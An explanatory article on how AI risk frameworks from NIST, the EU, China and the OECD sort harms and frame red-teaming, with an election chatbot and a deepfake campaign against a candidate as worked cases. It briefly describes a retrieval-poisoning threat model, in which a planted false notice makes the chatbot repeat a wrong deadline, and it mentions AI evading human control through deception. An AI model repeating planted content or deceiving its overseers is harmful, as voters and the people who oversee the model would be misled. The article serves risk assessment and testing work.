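# Categories of Harm and Red-Teaming Threat Models in AI Risk Management Frameworks

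## What harm categories, threat models and red-teaming are

Artificial intelligence (AI) risk management frameworks tell organisations how to find, measure and reduce the damage their AI systems may do. Governments and standards bodies write most of them, and following them is usually voluntary. A framework normally lists harm categories, which are named classes of damage such as discrimination or loss of privacy, so that organisations know what to look for. It may also recommend red-teaming, in which people test a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A threat model connects the harm categories to the red-teaming by describing in writing who or what could cause a particular harm, and how.

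The main framework in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Department of Commerce. Congress called for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023, after three workshops and public comment on a concept paper and two drafts. The framework is voluntary and open to organisations of any size or sector.

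The framework's core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers an organisation's policies and division of responsibility, and it applies at every stage. The other three can be applied to a particular system at one stage of its life. Mapping means working out where a system will operate, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. Measuring means analysing and tracking those risks, and managing means deciding which of them need action and then acting. Writing a threat model fits mostly under map, and red-teaming mostly under measure. NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the framework in December 2026 with the same four functions.

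NIST considers harm to individuals, groups, organisations, communities, society and the environment. It also describes AI systems as "socio-technical", meaning that the risk depends on the software, who operates it, how people use it and the society around it. This makes testing harder, because the same software can be harmless in one place and damaging in another.

### The basic terms

Suppose a county election office puts a chatbot on its website to answer voters' questions, and the chatbot sometimes gives the wrong registration deadline.

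| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Damage to people, groups, organisations, institutions or the environment | A voter registers too late and cannot vote |
| Hazard | A source of possible harm | The chatbot's tendency to state wrong dates |
| Risk | A possible harm, weighed by how likely it is and how severe it would be | The chance that voters miss the deadline because of the chatbot, taken together with the number of votes lost |
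| Harm category | A named class of harms in a framework, which tells an organisation what it must assess | Interference with democratic processes |
| Threat model | A written account of who or what could cause a harm, with what access and abilities, by what steps and to whom | A campaign worker with no special access posts a false notice on a web page that the chatbot searches, and the chatbot repeats the date to voters in one district |
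| Red-teaming | Structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm | Testers put a false notice in front of a copy of the chatbot and then question it as voters would |

A hazard can stay the same while the risk changes, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The chatbot's tendency to get dates wrong is the same hazard in March as in the last week of registration, but the risk is far greater in that last week. The county could also lower the risk without changing the hazard, for instance by printing the correct date in large type above the chat window.

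A harm category is too broad to test by itself. Interference with democratic processes could equally mean a forged recording of a candidate or thousands of machine-written letters to a legislature, and a test of the county's chatbot would reveal nothing about either. A threat model narrows the category to a particular way the harm could occur, which need not involve anyone who intends it. The chatbot may give a voter the wrong date because the county forgot to remove last year's leaflet from its files. The voter still loses the vote, although "interference" describes such a mistake poorly.

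NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, similarly separates cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. An intruder who takes control of the county's chatbot is carrying out a cyberattack. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as when a visitor gets the chatbot to write misleading leaflets. The forgotten leaflet is more like a malfunction.

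### The security meaning of red-teaming and the 2023 definition

The term "red team" comes from military exercises in which one side played the enemy, and computer security specialists later adopted it. A security red team attacks an organisation, with its permission, as a real intruder would, while its defenders, the blue team, try to notice and stop the attack. In this setting, the threat model describes the attacker. NIST (2026) still follows this tradition in a November 2026 draft report on adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Its classification of attacks covers the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

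President Joe Biden gave the term a wider meaning in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 30 October 2023. The order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort" that looks for weaknesses in an AI system. Testers often work with the system's developers and under controlled conditions. Dedicated teams usually do this testing, using adversarial methods to look for flaws such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen or unwanted behaviour, limitations of the system, and risks from its misuse.

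A security red team looks for ways to break into a system, and a real attack would usually harm the organisation that hired the team. The 2023 definition doesn't require an attacker. If the county's chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish than in English, it has a flaw even if every user is honest. The people harmed may also be outsiders who neither built the system nor agreed to its use. Success is also harder to judge. Testers can confirm whether an intruder reached the payroll records, but two careful testers can disagree about whether an answer is discriminatory. Someone therefore has to write down what counts as a failure before testing begins.

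The definition is also loose. Because it uses the words "often" and "most often", it still covers a test that outsiders run without the developer's help. It sets no minimum number of attempts, required level of access or pass mark. A company can therefore truthfully report that it has red-teamed its product whether its staff spent an afternoon typing provocative questions or it paid specialists for three months.

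When Biden told NIST to write guidelines for red-teaming, the emphasis moved back towards security. The guidelines were to help AI developers in general, but especially developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal values that a model acquires in training) that are useful in many contexts and are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. The order gives as examples:

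- making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting weaknesses automatically;
- evading human control through deception.

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses. None of the examples concerns discrimination or abuse of an individual, although the order's definition of red-teaming explicitly includes discriminatory outputs.

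### The request for information of December 2023

NIST then asked the public for help with these assignments through a request for information (RFI), a US agency's public call for written comments before it drafts guidance (NIST, 2023). It announced the RFI on 19 December 2023, with a deadline of 2 February 2024, and planned to use the replies in drafting guidance, on which the public could comment again. Respondents could choose their topics and submit up to 25 pages, and NIST preferred specific, actionable information to general statements. It would not accept confidential material. This probably limited what NIST learned about red-teaming, since companies may be least willing to publish the findings that would teach other developers the most.

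The social harms appear under the RFI's first main heading, AI safety and security. NIST was planning a companion to its framework that would cover generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. It invited comments on the risks and harms of these models and named four kinds of harm: repression, interference with democratic processes and institutions, gender-based violence, and human rights abuses. NIST later built the companion around twelve risks.

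NIST defined none of these, but it linked to *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), a speech Vice President Kamala Harris gave at the US embassy in London on 1 November 2023. Harris acknowledged the danger of AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons, which people often call existential threats, but argued that other threats were already doing harm and could feel just as existential to the people affected. Her examples were an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, and a public that can no longer tell fact from fiction.

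These examples only partly fit NIST's four labels. The deepfake photographs are clearly gender-based violence, the flood of disinformation bears on democratic processes, and the wrongful imprisonment could count as a human rights abuse. If "repression" means a government using AI to silence or control people, the speech contains no example of it. Harris blamed the father's imprisonment on a biased tool and did not suggest that anyone wanted him jailed for his opinions. No label obviously fits the healthcare case. Neither that case nor the facial recognition case needs generative AI, which was the subject of the planned companion. Harris was making a political argument for a wider idea of safety, and it would be unfair to expect testable definitions from such a speech. Still, a respondent who followed the link to find out what NIST meant by "repression" would not have found an answer there.

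NIST put a separate list of risks under its next task, which was to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do. Here it asked for "rigorous measurement approaches". The list includes:

- harmful effects when a system uses tools or controls physical equipment;
- the worsening of CBRN risks;
- help for malicious hackers, for example in discovering vulnerabilities;
- bias that enters through data, models or working practices;
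- risks that arise when one developer modifies a model made by another;
- effects on equity, including accessibility and human rights.

Human rights thus reappear as part of equity. Repression, democratic interference and gender-based violence reappear only if a respondent placed them under the last, very general item about impacts on individuals and society.

The red-teaming questions follow in a separate list of twelve topics. Only one topic mentions threat models. It covers current best practices for AI safety, including how to identify threat models and the associated dangerous capabilities. NIST also asked what red-teaming can and cannot find, how much access testers need, in what order they should proceed and what they should document.

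The county's chatbot illustrates three of the practical questions. NIST asked which backgrounds and skill levels a red team should combine. A security engineer might be able to plant a false notice, but an election clerk would be quicker to spot that an answer about postal votes is subtly wrong. NIST also asked whether small organisations can afford red-teaming as well as large ones, and a county office may have no money for it. The third question was about the proper unit of analysis, which could be a model, a system or a deployment. The model is the language model that the county rents from a developer. The system is the model plus the county's documents and instructions, and the deployment is the finished chatbot as voters use it during an election. The developer can test the model for months without discovering the wrong deadline, because the error is in a leaflet the developer has never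 seen.

NIST therefore put the social harms and the security harms in different parts of the notice. It requested methods of measurement for weapons and cyberattacks, and comments on the harms themselves for repression or gender-based violence. When it asked how to design exercises for different kinds of risk, it gave CBRN as its example of a security risk, and discriminatory output and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) as its examples of risks to individuals and society. In another part, on synthetic content, it asked how to prevent generative AI from producing intimate images of real people without their consent. This was the closest it came to a concrete form of gender-based violence, though it did not use that term there.

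The layout has limited significance, because the headings follow the separate tasks that Biden had assigned and NIST described its lists of topics as non-exhaustive. In the passage about the generative AI companion, NIST also asked about both red-teaming and human rights impact assessments, which examine whose rights a system may affect, how severely, and what remedy exists. A respondent could therefore propose a red-team exercise for gender-based violence, but had to make the connection without help from NIST, which a respondent who worked on biological weapons did not have to do.

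### Revocation and the change of name

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. On 23 January he told his advisers to work with the heads of agencies to review everything the government had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation did not end NIST's framework, which predates the order and originated with the Act of 2020. Biden's definition of AI red-teaming applied only for the purposes of his order, so it lost its official force, but it is still needed to understand what NIST meant by the term in the RFI.

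The vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). US agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in new official documents. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*. SI covers the same technologies that US law already defines as AI. That may change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

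The new name is easy to misunderstand, because the technology industry typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found both SI and AI on the websites of several departments, sometimes on the same page. NIST is also adopting the new term, and its *artificial intelligence* topic page has a note that many of its earlier publications use the old one. A NIST draft about "SI systems" can therefore cover the same ordinary chatbots as its 2023 AI guidance, and anyone searching for the agency's work on red-teaming has to try both terms.

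## Choosing a list of harms: how the main frameworks sort them

An organisation that wants to test an AI system for harm can start from a list that a government or standards body has already published. The list it chooses largely determines what its testers will look for. These lists overlap, but they sort harms by different principles: who is hurt, what the system produces, who or what causes the harm, how large the harm could be, or which right it violates. Most lists mix two or more of these principles, and each principle makes some harms easier to find than others.

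### The candidate's case

An invented case shows the difference. A woman is running for a county board. Four weeks before the vote, fake nude pictures of her appear in local social media groups. Someone made them by feeding her campaign portraits to an image-generating app. Over the next ten days, 40 accounts claiming to belong to residents publish about 300 posts about her, most of them written by a chatbot. Some posts call the pictures genuine, many insult her in sexual terms, and a few threaten to visit her home.

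She cancels two public meetings and gives up canvassing door to door. She stays on the ballot and loses narrowly, though nobody can show that she lost because of the pictures. A second woman, who had planned to stand at the next election, decides against it. The police never find out who was responsible. It may have been a rival's supporter, a former partner, or a county official who disliked the candidate's questions about a contract.

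The harm extends to voters, who lost two chances to question the candidate and may never see the second woman's name on a ballot. The kind of harm also depends on who was responsible. The same pictures would look like domestic abuse if a former partner was behind them, but would be closer to repression if an official used them to silence a critic.

### Sorting by who is hurt

Version 1.0 of NIST's main framework starts with whoever suffers the harm, and has three groups:

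- Harm to people covers individuals (their civil liberties, rights, physical or psychological safety and economic opportunity), groups (such as discrimination against part of the population) and society (such as damage to democratic participation or access to education).
- Harm to an organisation covers its business operations, security breaches, loss of money and damage to its reputation.
- Harm to an ecosystem covers systems that depend on one another, such as global finance and supply chains, as well as natural resources and the environment.

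This arrangement draws attention to people outside the organisation. The candidate never used the image app or the chatbot, so neither company would have found her by studying its customers. Her case fits all three levels of harm to people. She lost her sense of safety, her abusers attacked her as a woman, and democratic participation suffered.

However, these groups, like any broad harm category, give testers very little guidance. NIST developed the framework with more than 240 organisations over 18 months, and wording that so many could accept was likely to be general. The framework also lists both damage to an organisation's reputation and damage to a person's safety without ranking them, so a company could use the list conscientiously and still spend most of its effort on avoiding bad publicity.

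### Sorting by what the system produces

In July 2024 NIST published the companion for generative AI that it had been planning at the time of the RFI. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), also known as NIST AI 600-1, describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to weapons knowledge or designs.
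2. Confabulation: NIST's term for hallucination.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content: threats, incitement, encouragement of self-harm or crime, and hateful or stereotyping material.
4. Data privacy: leaks or unauthorised use of personal data, including the identification of people in supposedly anonymous data.
5. Environmental impacts: damage to ecosystems from the heavy computing that generative AI requires.
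6. Harmful bias or homogenisation: discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too uniform.
7. Human-AI configuration: people relying on a system too much, avoiding it without good reason, treating it as human or becoming emotionally entangled with it.
8. Information integrity: easier production and spread of content that blurs fact and fiction, including large disinformation campaigns.
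9. Information security: easier hacking with the help of AI, and new opportunities to attack AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: unauthorised copying of protected works, exposure of trade secrets, and plagiarism.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content: harmful imagery, including synthetic sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of adults who did not consent.
12. Value chain and component integration: data, models or software from other suppliers that nobody has properly vetted or can trace.

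Many of the risks NIST lists are kinds of output, but environmental damage and careless suppliers are not. NIST explains that it labelled each risk by its outcome, its object or its source, so the mixture is deliberate.

Outputs are convenient to test because a tester can ask an image generator for a forbidden kind of picture a hundred times and count how often it produces one. But an output alone may not show whether it is harmful. A nude portrait that a woman commissioned of herself can look like one that a stranger made to humiliate her, and testers cannot tell from the file whether she consented.

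This list divides the candidate's case among several risks. The fake pictures belong to risk 11, the threats and sexual insults to risk 3, and the claims that the pictures are genuine to risk 8. The use of her portraits raises a data privacy question. NIST also mentions the unauthorised use of a person's likeness under intellectual property, where it notes a continuing legal debate. If a company gives each risk to a different team, each team may see a modest problem and none may notice a coordinated attack on one woman. The list has no entry for the cancelled meetings or the second woman's decision.

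Democratic interference and gender-based violence were both in the RFI seven months earlier, but neither became one of the profile's twelve risks. NIST did cover parts of them. It noted that intimate images made without consent disproportionately affect women and sexual minorities, and that the consequences can include worse mental health, substance abuse and suicidal thoughts. For disinformation, it cited a synthetic picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely and briefly pushed down the stock market. But the profile has no entry that would make an organisation consider sexual images and election interference together.

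The numbering does not rank the risks. CBRN comes first, although NIST concluded from research available in 2024 that the language models of the time gave someone planning a biological attack minimal help beyond a search engine. NIST also limited the profile to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems. This made the list easier to defend but tied it to the evidence available in 2024. For example, it has no entry for loss of human control over AI, which the EU singled out a year later as one of four risks.

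### Sorting by who or what causes the harm

In a footnote, NIST offers another way to group the twelve risks: malfunction, misuse by people, and effects on society or the wider ecosystem. It based this grouping partly on an international scientific report on AI safety published by the UK. NIST asked for views on such a grouping in its April 2024 draft, and in the final version left the grouping to each organisation.

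| Group | Risks that NIST places there |
|---|---|
| Malfunction | Confabulation; dangerous or violent content; bias and homogenisation; value chain; data privacy |
| Misuse | CBRN; human-AI configuration; obscene or abusive content; information integrity; information security; data privacy |
| Society and ecosystem | Environmental impacts; intellectual property; data privacy |

Knowing the cause helps an organisation choose a remedy. A malfunction usually calls for a better system, while misuse may call for closing accounts, limiting access or going to the police. But the three groups don't divide the candidate's case sensibly, because the pictures fall under misuse and the threats under malfunction even if one person ordered both within the same hour. The misuse group also includes people who intend no harm but trust a chatbot too much. NIST acknowledges that some risks belong to more than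 one group, though it lists only data privacy more than once.

The cause of a harm may also remain unknown. Nobody discovered who attacked the candidate, so a company that recorded misuse only when it knew who did it and why would not have recorded this attack.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework classifies risks by where they arise. It comes from TC260, a national committee that writes cybersecurity standards under the guidance of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, has three classes. Inherent risks lie in the technology itself, such as biased training data or a model whose decisions nobody can explain. Application risks come from using the technology, and Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives misleading deepfakes and critical infrastructure failures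 as examples. Derivative risks are wider effects on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* gives examples including job losses, pressure on energy supplies, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation.

This order helps show how a fault in a model can spread to products and then to society. In the candidate's case, the pictures are an application risk, and the second woman's withdrawal might count as a derivative one. The three classes describe how harm spreads but do not specify who is harmed, so an organisation could work through all three without asking whether women in politics face a particular danger.

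*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. It identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on work as secondary reasons. This matters to anyone using the list to look for repression, because rules on harmful content could help remove the fake pictures of the candidate, but a government could also use them to remove her questions about the contract. A list of dangerous outputs cannot prevent this unless it also treats the suppression of lawful speech as a harm.

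TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced version 2.0 in September 2026. It keeps the three classes, and its section on application risks is longer than the other two combined. The main addition is a separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. TC260 warns that agents can carry dangers from cyberspace into the physical world, and that self-improving AI might develop faster than people can foresee or control.

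The framework is guidance, not law, but Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies. A Chinese developer therefore has reason to follow the list.

### Sorting by how large the harm could be

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to deal with "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how they can do this. The code is voluntary, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes, and signing it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. Its safety and security chapter gives companies two ways to find systemic risks.

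By the first route, every signatory must assess four risks:

- CBRN: the model enables an attack or accident, for instance by making it much easier to design or obtain a weapon.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated, large-scale cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

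The first three closely resemble the examples in Biden's 2023 definition of dual-use foundation models. The European Commission notes that the fourth, manipulation, could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights, "including exploitation based on protected characteristics".

By the second route, each signatory draws up its own list of possible risks. It must consider five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that the signatory has to draw on:

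- major accidents, and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure;
- public mental health, the environment, non-human welfare and economic security;
- freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and democratic processes;
- concentration of power;
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including sexual abuse images of children and intimate images of people who did not consent.

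The signatory must then examine the nature and sources of these risks and decide which are systemic for its model. It must treat those like the four compulsory risks, by writing scenarios, evaluating the model, estimating the risk and deciding whether it is acceptable. The Code does not require it to analyse the others further.

A risk is systemic only if it is specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the many products and services built on a model. A model's wide reach, harm that spreads quickly, and damage that is difficult to reverse can also support classifying a risk as systemic.

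A developer could argue that the candidate's case fails these tests. The voters of one county are hardly a large population, although the entry on manipulation gives no figure for how large it must be, and a candidate for a county board is not yet a high-stakes decision-maker. Intimate images are among the listed examples, but making a convincing fake does not require one of the most advanced models.

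The opposing argument is that such cases should be considered together. If people use one popular model against hundreds of local candidates, its reach could produce a large effect even though each campaign is small. Signatories are also meant to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and it would be odd to name intimate images as an example if they could never qualify. This argument is strongest on scale and weakest on the condition about advanced capabilities. A developer would have to show that its model adds something older image generators lack, such as the ability to run the whole campaign of pictures, accounts and posts with little human help. Testers could check that, but not by testing only whether the model can draw a naked person.

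Sorting by size directs scarce specialists to events where a single failure could kill many people. It misses harms that are severe for each victim but rarely affect many people at once. It also requires estimates of events that may never have happened. Version 2.0 of China's framework has a related system with five grades, from low to extremely serious risk. According to SESEC, the grade depends on where people use an AI application, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. None of these factors directly measures how badly one person suffers, so a simple, little-known app that digitally undresses people in photographs could receive a lower grade than its victims would expect.

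### Sorting by which right is affected

Under a rights-based list, an organisation asks which legal or moral entitlement the harm violates. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, partly takes this approach. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

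- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD wrote this definition so that countries could report real events in comparable ways. Only its third kind of harm concerns rights, and the other three describe what was damaged. The candidate's case easily meets the definition. The fake pictures violated her privacy and dignity, the threats may have harmed her health, and the campaign interfered with her right to take part in public life. The definition covers indirect harm, so the case counts even though a person chose to publish what the app produced.

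Rights are useful because they come with duties and remedies, which lead to the questions of who should have protected the candidate and what she can demand now. They cover her lost meetings as well as the pictures. They also reveal conflicts that other lists do not show. A filter that blocks every sexual or insulting post about a politician would spare her some abuse, but it might also block a report about the abuse or a crude but lawful joke.

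Human rights are hard to test against because they are broad and disputed, and assessing them takes specialist methods. Human rights law also places its main duties on states, so a company may be unsure which apply to it. Some harms don't fit well into a list of rights, such as the slow loss of trust among voters who have seen too many fakes. An incident definition applies only after something has happened, and an organisation that relies on past reports will underestimate abuse that victims are ashamed or afraid to report.

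### Where the three social harms appear

The lists differ most clearly in how they treat three of the subjects that NIST raised in 2023. "No entry" in the table means the subject has no main heading of its own.

| List | Democracy | Gender-based violence | Human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | Named under harm to society | No entry; split between individual safety and discrimination against a group | Named under harm to individuals |
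| NIST generative AI profile (2024) | No entry; disinformation is under information integrity | No entry; split between abusive content and dangerous content | No entry; split among privacy, bias and other risks |
| EU Code: must assess (2025) | Part of harmful manipulation | No entry; partly covered by exploitation of protected characteristics | Part of harmful manipulation |
| EU Code: must consider (2025) | Named as an example | No entry; intimate images are an example | Fundamental rights are one of five main types |
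| China's framework (2025 and 2026) | No entry; misleading deepfakes are an application risk | No entry; deepfakes are an application risk | No entry; bias is both an inherent and a derivative risk |
| OECD incident definition (2024) | No entry; may count as a violation of rights or harm to communities | No entry; may count as harm to health or a violation of rights | Named |

None of the frameworks has a heading for gender-based violence. Where they include it, they mostly cover sexual imagery, which leaves out threats, stalking and the effect on women who see what happened to someone else. Repression, the fourth subject in the RFI, has no heading either. The closest entries are civil liberties in NIST's framework, and freedom of expression and concentration of power in the EU Code. An organisation that wants to test for these harms will have to gather them from several places or add a heading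 itself.

### Studies that compare many lists

Researchers have tried to organize the growing number of lists by combining them. The largest effort is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For its first edition, in August 2024, the team searched the research literature, followed up references and consulted experts. They extracted 777 risks from 43 documents that classified AI risks. A later edition contains more than 1,700 risks from 74 documents.

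The MIT team classified every risk under two schemes. The first records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after the system's release. The second sorts risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, malicious use, and discrimination and toxicity. The first edition divided these domains into 23 subdomains, and the team later added another for risks from several AI systems interacting. Using two schemes avoids the problem with NIST's footnote, because a threat can be recorded as both toxic content and deliberate misuse.

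In the repository's first edition, the average document covered only 34% of the 23 smaller domains, and the most complete covered about 70%. This is good evidence that a single list will leave gaps. The totals are weaker evidence about the risks themselves, because the repository records what authors have discussed rather than how often or how badly people are harmed. The 777 entries include many versions of the same danger in different words, and a danger that appears in twenty documents may just be a common topic among people who write these lists.

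Its domains still split the candidate's case. Humiliating or sexual imagery comes under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, while the insults fit toxic content and the fake residents fit disinformation and influence at scale. The causes are clearer, because a human acted on purpose after the systems' release, even though nobody knows who it was.

AIR 2024, a study by academic and industry researchers, draws 314 categories of risk from eight government policies in the EU, the United States and China, and from 16 policies of AI companies. It arranges the categories in four levels. The top-level groups are system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights risks. Because the categories come from rules, they show what governments and companies have said they want to restrict. The same researchers built a set of test prompts based on the categories, so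 an organisation can move from the list to testing more quickly than with MIT's.

AIR 2024 describes more of the candidate's case than any of the official lists. Its categories cover sexual images without consent, harassment, defamation, privacy violations and discouraging people from taking part in democracy. One campaign can easily fall into five categories, so an organisation that counts each as a separate harm will believe it has found five problems. Because AIR 2024 is a study of policies, its categories also reflect the priorities of those policies. They include disruption of social order, which a government may use to describe peaceful protest.

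### Choosing a list and counting each harm once

Which list an organisation should use first depends on its position. A developer that has signed the EU Code has to begin with the four compulsory risks, because it has promised to assess them. The company behind the image app needs a list of outputs, and NIST's twelve risks are a practical start if it adds consent. An election office that rents a chatbot can't examine the model very deeply, but it knows the voters and candidates, so NIST's older list of people, organisations and ecosystems would suit it better.

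One list is rarely enough for the social harms. A sensible approach is to use a list of who is hurt to decide what matters, then a list of outputs to decide what to test. In the candidate's case, the first list would include harm to a woman in politics and to the voters she could no longer meet, and the second would include sexual images, threats and false claims. Starting with outputs risks testing only the sexual images, since they are the easiest to count.

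Before adopting a list, an organisation should check several things:

- The list should cover people who never use the system.
- Each entry should be specific enough that two testers would usually agree on whether a case belongs to it. Where it is not, the organisation needs to write its own definition.
- The organisation should know what the authors left out on purpose, such as speculative risks in NIST's profile or small-scale harms in the EU Code.
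- It should record the version, because lists change. China has published three in three years.
- It should keep a heading for harms that fit nowhere and review it regularly. If several cases under that heading are alike, the list needs a new entry.

Overlaps between entries are harmless if the organisation counts events rather than labels, which it can do by giving each event one record with as many labels as apply. The attack on the candidate would be one record with labels for sexual images, threats, disinformation and democratic participation. It would appear in reports on both sexual images and elections but add only one to the overall total.

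The same rule applies to test results. Suppose testers make 200 attempts to get abusive material from a system that generates both pictures and text. Thirty attempts produce a sexual image and 24 produce a threat, including 14 that produce both. Adding the two categories gives 54, or 27% of 200, but this counts those 14 attempts twice. Only 40 attempts (30 + 24 − 14) produced at least one harmful result, so the attack success rate is 20%. The organisation can also publish the rate for each category, but it should not add the rates together.

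Overlapping labels can also distort severity scores. If a team scores the candidate's distress three times, under privacy, abusive content and human rights, her case may outrank a worse one that has only one label. The team can avoid this by listing the separate losses first and scoring each of them once. Her distress, the voters' lost meetings and the second woman's withdrawal would then each get one score.

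Finally, the organisation has to decide what to compare the harm with. NIST points out that harm presumes some baseline that the AI system makes worse, and that people can reasonably disagree about the right baseline when the harm is a difference between groups. In the candidate's case, somebody with patience and editing software could have forged the pictures without AI. That affects how much of the harm the image app added, though it doesn't reduce what she suffered. The organisation should therefore record the damage to her separately from how much faster, cheaper or more convincing the app made the attack.

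## Making interference with democratic processes testable

NIST left "interference with democratic processes" undefined, so a tester has to define it first. One way is to start with what an election needs. People must be able to find out how to vote, know who is trying to influence them, take part without fear and trust an honest count. Interference then means damaging any of these through deception, concealment or threats. This definition excludes unpopular opinions and rough campaigning, and the interference it covers divides into six harms.

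### Six harms a tester can observe

| Harm | Who suffers it | What a tester can observe | What a test of the model alone cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| False voting instructions | Voters who follow them | A wrong date, place, method or eligibility rule in an answer | Whether voters saw the answer, believed it and failed to vote |
| Impersonation of candidates or officials | The person imitated, and anyone who is fooled | A recognisable face or voice with words the person never said | Whether the fake reached voters and whether they took it for real |
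| Covert influence campaigns | People who misjudge how many others hold a view | Many messages in the voices of invented people | Whether platforms remove the accounts and whether anyone reads them |
| Targeted persuasion | People whom a hidden sponsor steers | Arguments that follow a secret instruction or a profile of the listener | How often such conversations happen, and whether they change votes |
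| Intimidation of voters or election workers | The people threatened, and the voters whom those workers serve | A threat, or help in finding someone's home | Whether anyone sends it, and whether the recipient stays away or resigns |
| Damage to trust in results | Voters and the rightful winner | Invented evidence of fraud, such as fake footage of burning ballots | Whether confidence falls, and whether AI was the reason |

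False voting instructions are the easiest to test, because an election office can confirm the right answer. Testers still have to decide which errors matter. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, but an outdated name for the head of the election office probably won't.

One message can also combine two harms, such as impersonation and false voting instructions. In January 2024, a political consultant arranged automated calls to New Hampshire voters that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary would not have stopped anyone from voting then.

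Covert campaigns need a different kind of test. Helping a resident write a letter to a newspaper is an ordinary use of a chatbot, but writing for 40 invented residents, as in the case of the county board candidate, is not. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, warns that increasingly autonomous AI agents could make deceptive campaigns far cheaper to run. A tester who only asks for sample posts would miss this risk. The tester would learn more by giving an agent the whole campaign to run in a closed environment and recording how many hours of human work remain.

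Intimidating messages may look harmless. A keyword filter would not catch a threat in a polite note to a poll worker that mentions her street and her children's school. The reviewer must know how such notes arrive and how the recipient would interpret them. Sexualised abuse of politicians needs separate tests.

Damage to trust is the hardest harm to test for, partly because it can happen when nobody has used AI. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, noted in a review of the 2024 US election that many viral fakes were real material deceptively edited by older means. It also noted that Donald Trump falsely claimed a picture of a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-generated. Testing an image generator could not have caught that claim, because no generator had produced the picture.

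### Where lawful politics ends

Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, released a radio ad that used AI to imitate Governor Maura Healey's voice. According to the website Metodo Viral, the ad had no explicit notice that it was AI-generated, and its caption described it as what her ads would sound like if she were honest. People who read the caption will probably recognise a joke, but people who hear the ad on a car radio won't see the caption. The same clip can therefore be satire in one place and impersonation in another, so testers should judge it as voters would encounter it. Shortsleeve's campaign also showed Healey as the Grinch, which is easier to judge because nobody would mistake it for real footage.

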